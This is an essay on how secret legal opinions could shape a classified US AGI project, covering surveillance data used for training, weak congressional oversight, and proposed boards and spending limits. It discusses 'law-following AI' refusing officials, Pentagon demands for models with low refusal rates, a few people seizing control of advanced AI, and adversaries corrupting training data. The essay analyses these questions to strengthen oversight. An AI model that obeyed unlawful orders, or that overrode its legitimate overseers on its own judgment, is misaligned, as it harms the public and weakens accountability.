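On October 4, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Associated Press (2026). Its members include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Its stated job is to coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, religious organizations and others. It has no budget or statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). But it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and legal advice written for a group that close to the president may have a better claim to the presidential communications privilege than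 advice for an ordinary agency.

Trump went further in a June directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It lets military and intelligence agencies develop AI themselves when commercial products are unsuitable. Officials must also plan high-security computing centers and set up exchanges for agencies to share AI data and models. The directive bans the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but like an all-lawful-uses clause, the ban depends on what government lawyers consider lawful. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days. The public cannot tell whether the annex interprets any of the laws that agencies must obey under the directive.

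The Energy Department has a public AI program for scientific research, the Genesis Mission. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump compared the effort the program required with that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

The Pentagon also wants far more computing power. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requested $1.45 trillion, including $350 billion in "mandatory" money, which Congress provides outside its yearly spending bills. MeriTalk reported that the request included $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, of which $46 billion was for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal". *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reported $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal initiative in 2027. The two figures have different scopes, so they can't be added together.

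These requests do not show that the Pentagon is building AGI, since it also needs computers to run companies' models. But the type of funding affects oversight. One new program, Sovereign AI Infrastructure, would run entirely on mandatory funding, according to Defence Blog. Agencies often answer congressional committees' questions because they need the committees' votes every year. An agency has less reason to cooperate on a program that already has several years of funding.

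### The case for a national project

In *The Project*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argues that private labs cannot protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world. He expects a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, perhaps under a joint venture between the government, AI labs and cloud companies. He considers the government safer than a company because courts, laws and norms have restrained it for centuries, and he cites generals' refusal of illegal orders as one example.

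This argument assumes those restraints would still work inside a secret project. A general who thinks an order is illegal may find that OLC has already approved it in an opinion the general cannot read. In 2003 the military's own lawyers objected to OLC's view of interrogation law, but OLC's view prevailed. Courts also cannot restrain a program if nobody can bring a case about it.

Aschenbrenner recognizes part of the problem. He says that Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project and writes, "We probably shouldn't repeat that here." (Officials did brief a few congressional leaders in 1944, when they needed more money.) He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. But confirmation would let senators judge only the nominee, not the legal opinions the nominee would later sign. For example, the Senate confirmed Jay Bybee as head of OLC less than a year before he signed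 the 2002 interrogation memos.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives oversight much more attention. Harris and Harris run the consultancy Gladstone AI and interviewed more than 100 specialists about how a national project could work. They think it would need checks from the start to stop a small group from seizing control of the technology. But they concede that checks slow a project down, and that security requires keeping information about major decisions within a small circle. They recommend borrowing from the nuclear chain of command, for example by requiring several people to approve a major decision independently. They also recommend that overseers talk directly to researchers, and that researchers have a duty to report problems and protection when they do.

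A nuclear-style system can confirm that an order came from the right person, but the order may still rest on a bad legal opinion. Harris and Harris conclude that the United States could not hide an AGI project from its adversaries because it would use so much energy, and everyone they spoke to agreed. If China is going to find out that the project exists, officials cannot justify hiding its basic legal authority by saying that publication would reveal the project. Harris and Harris also think the United States would gain allies by publicly committing to as much transparency and oversight as possible.

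The main legal argument against a central project is that it would remove outsiders who can say no. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 produced a public dispute, two court rulings and a debate about surveillance law. If the leading labs had already merged into a government project, a classified memo could have settled the same disagreement.

### A hypothetical request for intercepted messages

Suppose a classified AGI project runs short of good training data. The NSA holds a huge archive of intercepted emails and calls, including many between foreign targets and Americans, and the project's director wants to train a model on all of it. Nobody has reported such a request.

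The lawyers would first ask how the NSA had collected the messages. For Section 702 messages, court-approved procedures limit what agencies may keep and share about Americans. Messages the NSA collected abroad under Executive Order 12333 mostly fall outside the FISA Court's control, though a 2014 law bars agencies from keeping them for more than five years, with several exceptions. The Fourth Amendment could apply to either set.

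They would then have to decide what ordinary words such as "retain" and "share" mean when applied to a model. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It does not normally store a copy of each message, although models can memorize some passages. If the NSA deletes a message after five years, does it still "retain" the message if a model was trained on it? If the project gives the model to the FBI, has it "shared" every message in the training data?

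FISA defines a "query" as the use of terms to retrieve messages from a storage system. An analyst who asks a trained model about an American gets newly written text, so a lawyer could conclude that the analyst has retrieved nothing and that the query rules do not apply. The FISA Court's March 2026 ruling reportedly interpreted "query" broadly, but it concerned database filters, and the government appealed.

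Each of these narrow readings is arguable, but together they would let the project use the whole archive almost without restriction.

White House lawyers ask the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) for advice. They describe a filter that will remove Americans' names before training, and OLC relies on their description, as it relied on the CIA's account of its interrogation techniques. The signed opinion binds every agency in the project and largely protects from prosecution anyone who follows it in good faith.

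The opinion could also determine whether a court reviews the question. If OLC finds that the existing Section 702 procedures allow training, the government doesn't have to ask the FISA Court to approve new ones. The court then has no reason to appoint an amicus and issues no ruling that the government would have to review for release. The project could also avoid the court by using only messages collected under Executive Order 12333.

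**Who is read in.** The White House gives access to a few lawyers, the heads of the agencies involved and the engineers who load the data. The engineers know what went into the model but have not read the opinion, and the lawyers who have read it have never examined the data. If the filter misses half the Americans in the archive, possibly nobody will notice that the opinion rests on a false assumption.

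**Notice to Congress.** If the training counts as an intelligence activity, the intelligence committees should hear about it and its legal basis. But the Pentagon or the Energy Department might call it weapons research. The Pentagon could run it as a highly restricted "special access program". A separate law requires it to notify the defense committees of these programs, but the defense secretary can limit especially sensitive details to each committee's chair and senior minority member. Neither law expressly entitles members to OLC's opinion.

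People whose messages helped train the model could not prove it, so a judge would probably dismiss their suit for lack of standing. A criminal defendant would have a better chance of challenging the surveillance in court. If the model flagged someone as a possible spy and the FBI then built a case, FISA would require prosecutors to give notice of evidence "derived from" surveillance. But the model would have learned from millions of messages, and probably nobody could say which of them led it to flag this person, so prosecutors might decide they had nothing to disclose.

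Someone who learned of the opinion could request it under FOIA. The government would cite classification and the protection of intelligence methods. It would also cite the presidential communications privilege, because the White House had asked for the advice. If the requester sued, the case could take years.

By then the model might be in use across the government. After Judge Bates ruled against the NSA in 2011, the agency could delete the messages it had collected under the old rules. But engineers cannot reliably remove the influence of particular messages from a trained model, so the only dependable remedy might be to train a new one without them. Officials would have a strong reason to look for any reasonable argument that the old model was lawful. Justice Department lawyers looked for such an argument in 2004, when they found Stellar Wind already running.

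A project that needed a private company's computers would face different obstacles. The government would most likely rely on the Defense Production Act, which Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that under the act, the president can compel companies to accept defense contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies and facilities. Read literally, the act would let the president take enough computing power to make large private training runs impossible, though experts dispute whether that would work without approval from Congress or the courts. OLC would have to decide how far the act reached and whether the Constitution required the government to pay compensation.

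Unlike the people whose data is in the NSA's archive, the company would know what had happened, and it could afford to sue. President Truman's seizure of the steel mills reached the Supreme Court within weeks because he announced it and the owners objected. But a company might accept a classified order if the government paid well and the law protected the company from its customers' lawsuits. The customers would then lose their computing capacity without learning why.

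### What AI adds to the problem

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, uses the phrase "double black box" for the use of hard-to-understand AI systems inside secretive agencies. In an excerpt from her 2025 book, which the Miller Center published as *Losing public law values*, she warns that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially one from a contractor. They may not be able to tell whether an agency collected some of it without a required warrant. She also warns that power will shift toward engineers, who choose what a system prioritizes and may have no legal training. Even with simpler technology, Deeks recalls, the intelligence director's office misunderstood how some NSA surveillance tools worked and misinformed the FISA Court.

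She also suspects that AI will weaken leaks and disagreements between agencies as checks on the executive branch. Leaks exposed the torture memo, Stellar Wind and the phone records program, and a dispute between the Justice Department and the White House changed Stellar Wind in 2004. If AI does the work of a hundred analysts, there are fewer people who might object or call a reporter. An AGI project could have even fewer such people than most programs, because it would probably automate its own research. Harris and Harris think a few people, or even one, could end up controlling a lab's most advanced work.

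Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, worries in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI could strengthen presidential control. He points out that no president can follow what nearly three million federal employees are doing. He imagines a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts that checks every government memo against the president's views. Officials would lose much of the independence that now lets them delay a bad order or argue with it. He thinks such delay and argument may help protect the country from tyranny.

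Legal advice would be an obvious use for such a system. If a lawyer had doubts like Patrick Philbin's, the software could mark them as contrary to the president's policy before any colleague read them. Presidents can already appoint OLC lawyers who share their views, so AI would strengthen an existing form of control. But AI could also improve the advice. A model that checked John Yoo's surveillance opinion would very likely have flagged that it left out FISA's wartime provision and the steel seizure case. Whether lawyers got that help would depend on who wrote the model's instructions.

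### Whose interpretation a model should follow

One proposed safeguard is "law-following AI", a model built to refuse when officials ask for something illegal, as a conscientious employee might. Such refusals could matter greatly in a project with few human employees. Rozenshtein lists law-following AI among possible responses to presidential overreach but notes that researchers still have to work out how to teach a model what "following the law" means.

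Secret law makes that question harder. If developers trained the model to read published law as a careful outside lawyer would, it would refuse some operations that OLC had secretly approved. Most people would now welcome a refusal in the case of the 2002 interrogation memos. But OLC is sometimes right, and its reasoning may depend on classified facts the model lacks. The government would also object that a company's training had given the model a veto over elected officials, the same complaint it made about Anthropic.

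Alternatively, the government could give the model OLC's classified opinions and train it to treat them as binding, as the executive branch does now. But the model would never have second thoughts about an opinion, as a human official might. Under the August 2002 memos, such a model would have had no legal reason to refuse to help plan a waterboarding session.

The current directive is closer to the second approach. White House policy requires AI systems to operate in line with "applicable laws, government policies, and guidance", and lawyers could easily count an OLC opinion among these. The Pentagon may also want models that seldom refuse. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Demanded OpenAI Build AI That 'Rarely Says No' to Military Orders* (2026) describes a Pentagon document that called for minimal refusal rates. OpenAI and officials dispute whether that wording was in the final contract.

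Either kind of model would have trouble distinguishing a real secret opinion from a false claim that one existed. In 2003 the CIA relied on legal "bullet points" that OLC later said it had never issued as an opinion. An official could similarly tell a model that the Justice Department had approved a plan, and the model would have no public record to check.

As a compromise, the model could follow published law unless the government supplied an authenticated classified opinion. The system would record each use of the opinion and send a copy to someone outside the project, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee. Officials could load opinions in advance so that the model did not refuse a request during an emergency. This arrangement would ensure that someone outside the project knew about a bad opinion, but it would not correct the opinion.

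### How far the comparison holds

A court reviewed the phone records and Section 702 programs and sometimes ruled against the government. But no law requires a judge to approve the training or use of a powerful AI model, so unless an AGI project used data that FISA covers, OLC might have the last word on its legality, as it did on interrogation.

But Congress might openly authorize the project, which it never did for Stellar Wind before 2007. Harris and Harris say that major government funding would need Congress's support. A public vote would settle whether the project itself was legal, but government lawyers could still secretly interpret the new law broadly. OLC read Congress's 2001 authorization of military force as an exemption from FISA. If Congress authorized all necessary steps to build AGI, lawyers could argue that it had set aside privacy law too. Congress could prevent this by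 stating that FISA and other named laws still applied.

The project would also depend on private companies and their staff. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). AI researchers have more influence than most intelligence employees because they are hard to replace and many could leave for another job if they objected to what they saw.

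But private participation did not stop earlier programs. Phone companies helped with Stellar Wind partly because the Attorney General had signed the orders. Deeks notes that FOIA does not apply to contractors, so a project could keep some records from the public by leaving them with a company. Under the June directive, agencies must also make sure that no supplier can disable an AI system the military depends on or block its use. The researchers' influence would also shrink as AI took over more of their work.

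The greatest difference may be that an AGI project would often have little law to interpret. Congress has passed no statute that sets when a government model is too dangerous to train, or how many people must agree before it acts. With no rule for a secret opinion to distort, officials would make these choices themselves, and lawyers would confirm that nothing forbade them. Disclosing legal opinions would not solve that problem unless Congress also wrote rules.

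### Safeguards

The simplest protection would be a published legal basis. A statute could name the agency in charge, list the laws that continue to apply and state whether the project may train on Americans' private messages. It could also require a public summary of any OLC opinion that interpreted those rules. Researchers, judges and voters could then recognize a violation if they learned of one, although publication would not make the project obey the law.

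Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what they are permitted to do. Its members would be technical experts, and internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks. Employees could raise safety concerns through a representative to keep their names secret, and the process would have to resolve those concerns as well as record them.

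Technical experts can judge whether a model is dangerous, but they may miss a weak legal argument. The board would need a lawyer with access to every opinion written for the project, and employees should be able to raise concerns with the board about whether their work is legal. An engineer who saw that a filter was letting through Americans' names could then report it without having read the relevant opinion.

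A president might also reject the board's authority. Rozenshtein describes a Supreme Court increasingly willing to let presidents control and dismiss agency heads, so a president might be able to fire the board's members. OLC could go further and conclude that Congress may not stop a commander in chief from training a weapon during a crisis. It made a similar argument about the torture statute in 2002. If the new opinion were secret, the board might learn of it only after the project had ignored one of the board's decisions.

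Congress has more control over money. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) discusses a system that would advise the president directly, and suggests that Congress could forbid spending on it unless it preserved its prompts, outputs and logs. The same condition would work for an AGI project, and Congress could also forbid spending on a large training run without the board's written approval. Good records of the training data would help with the tracing problem that Deeks describes. These conditions would have to be in the law that provided the money, because a project with years of mandatory funding could otherwise wait out a hostile Congress.

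These safeguards would be easier to accept if the government separated technical secrets from legal rules. It has good reasons to hide a model's weights and training methods, the layout of the data centers, and the foreign networks that supply the data. Publishing a rule on whether the project may use Americans' emails would reveal none of these. Congress made a similar distinction in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which publicly established who would control nuclear weapons and which congressional committee would oversee them, while keeping the designs secret.

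Some rules would be harder to publish. If the government announced that it trained models on intercepted foreign messages, an adversary could send messages designed to corrupt the training. But a careful adversary would probably already suspect the training, and the government could publish the rule for Americans' messages without confirming that it used anyone else's.
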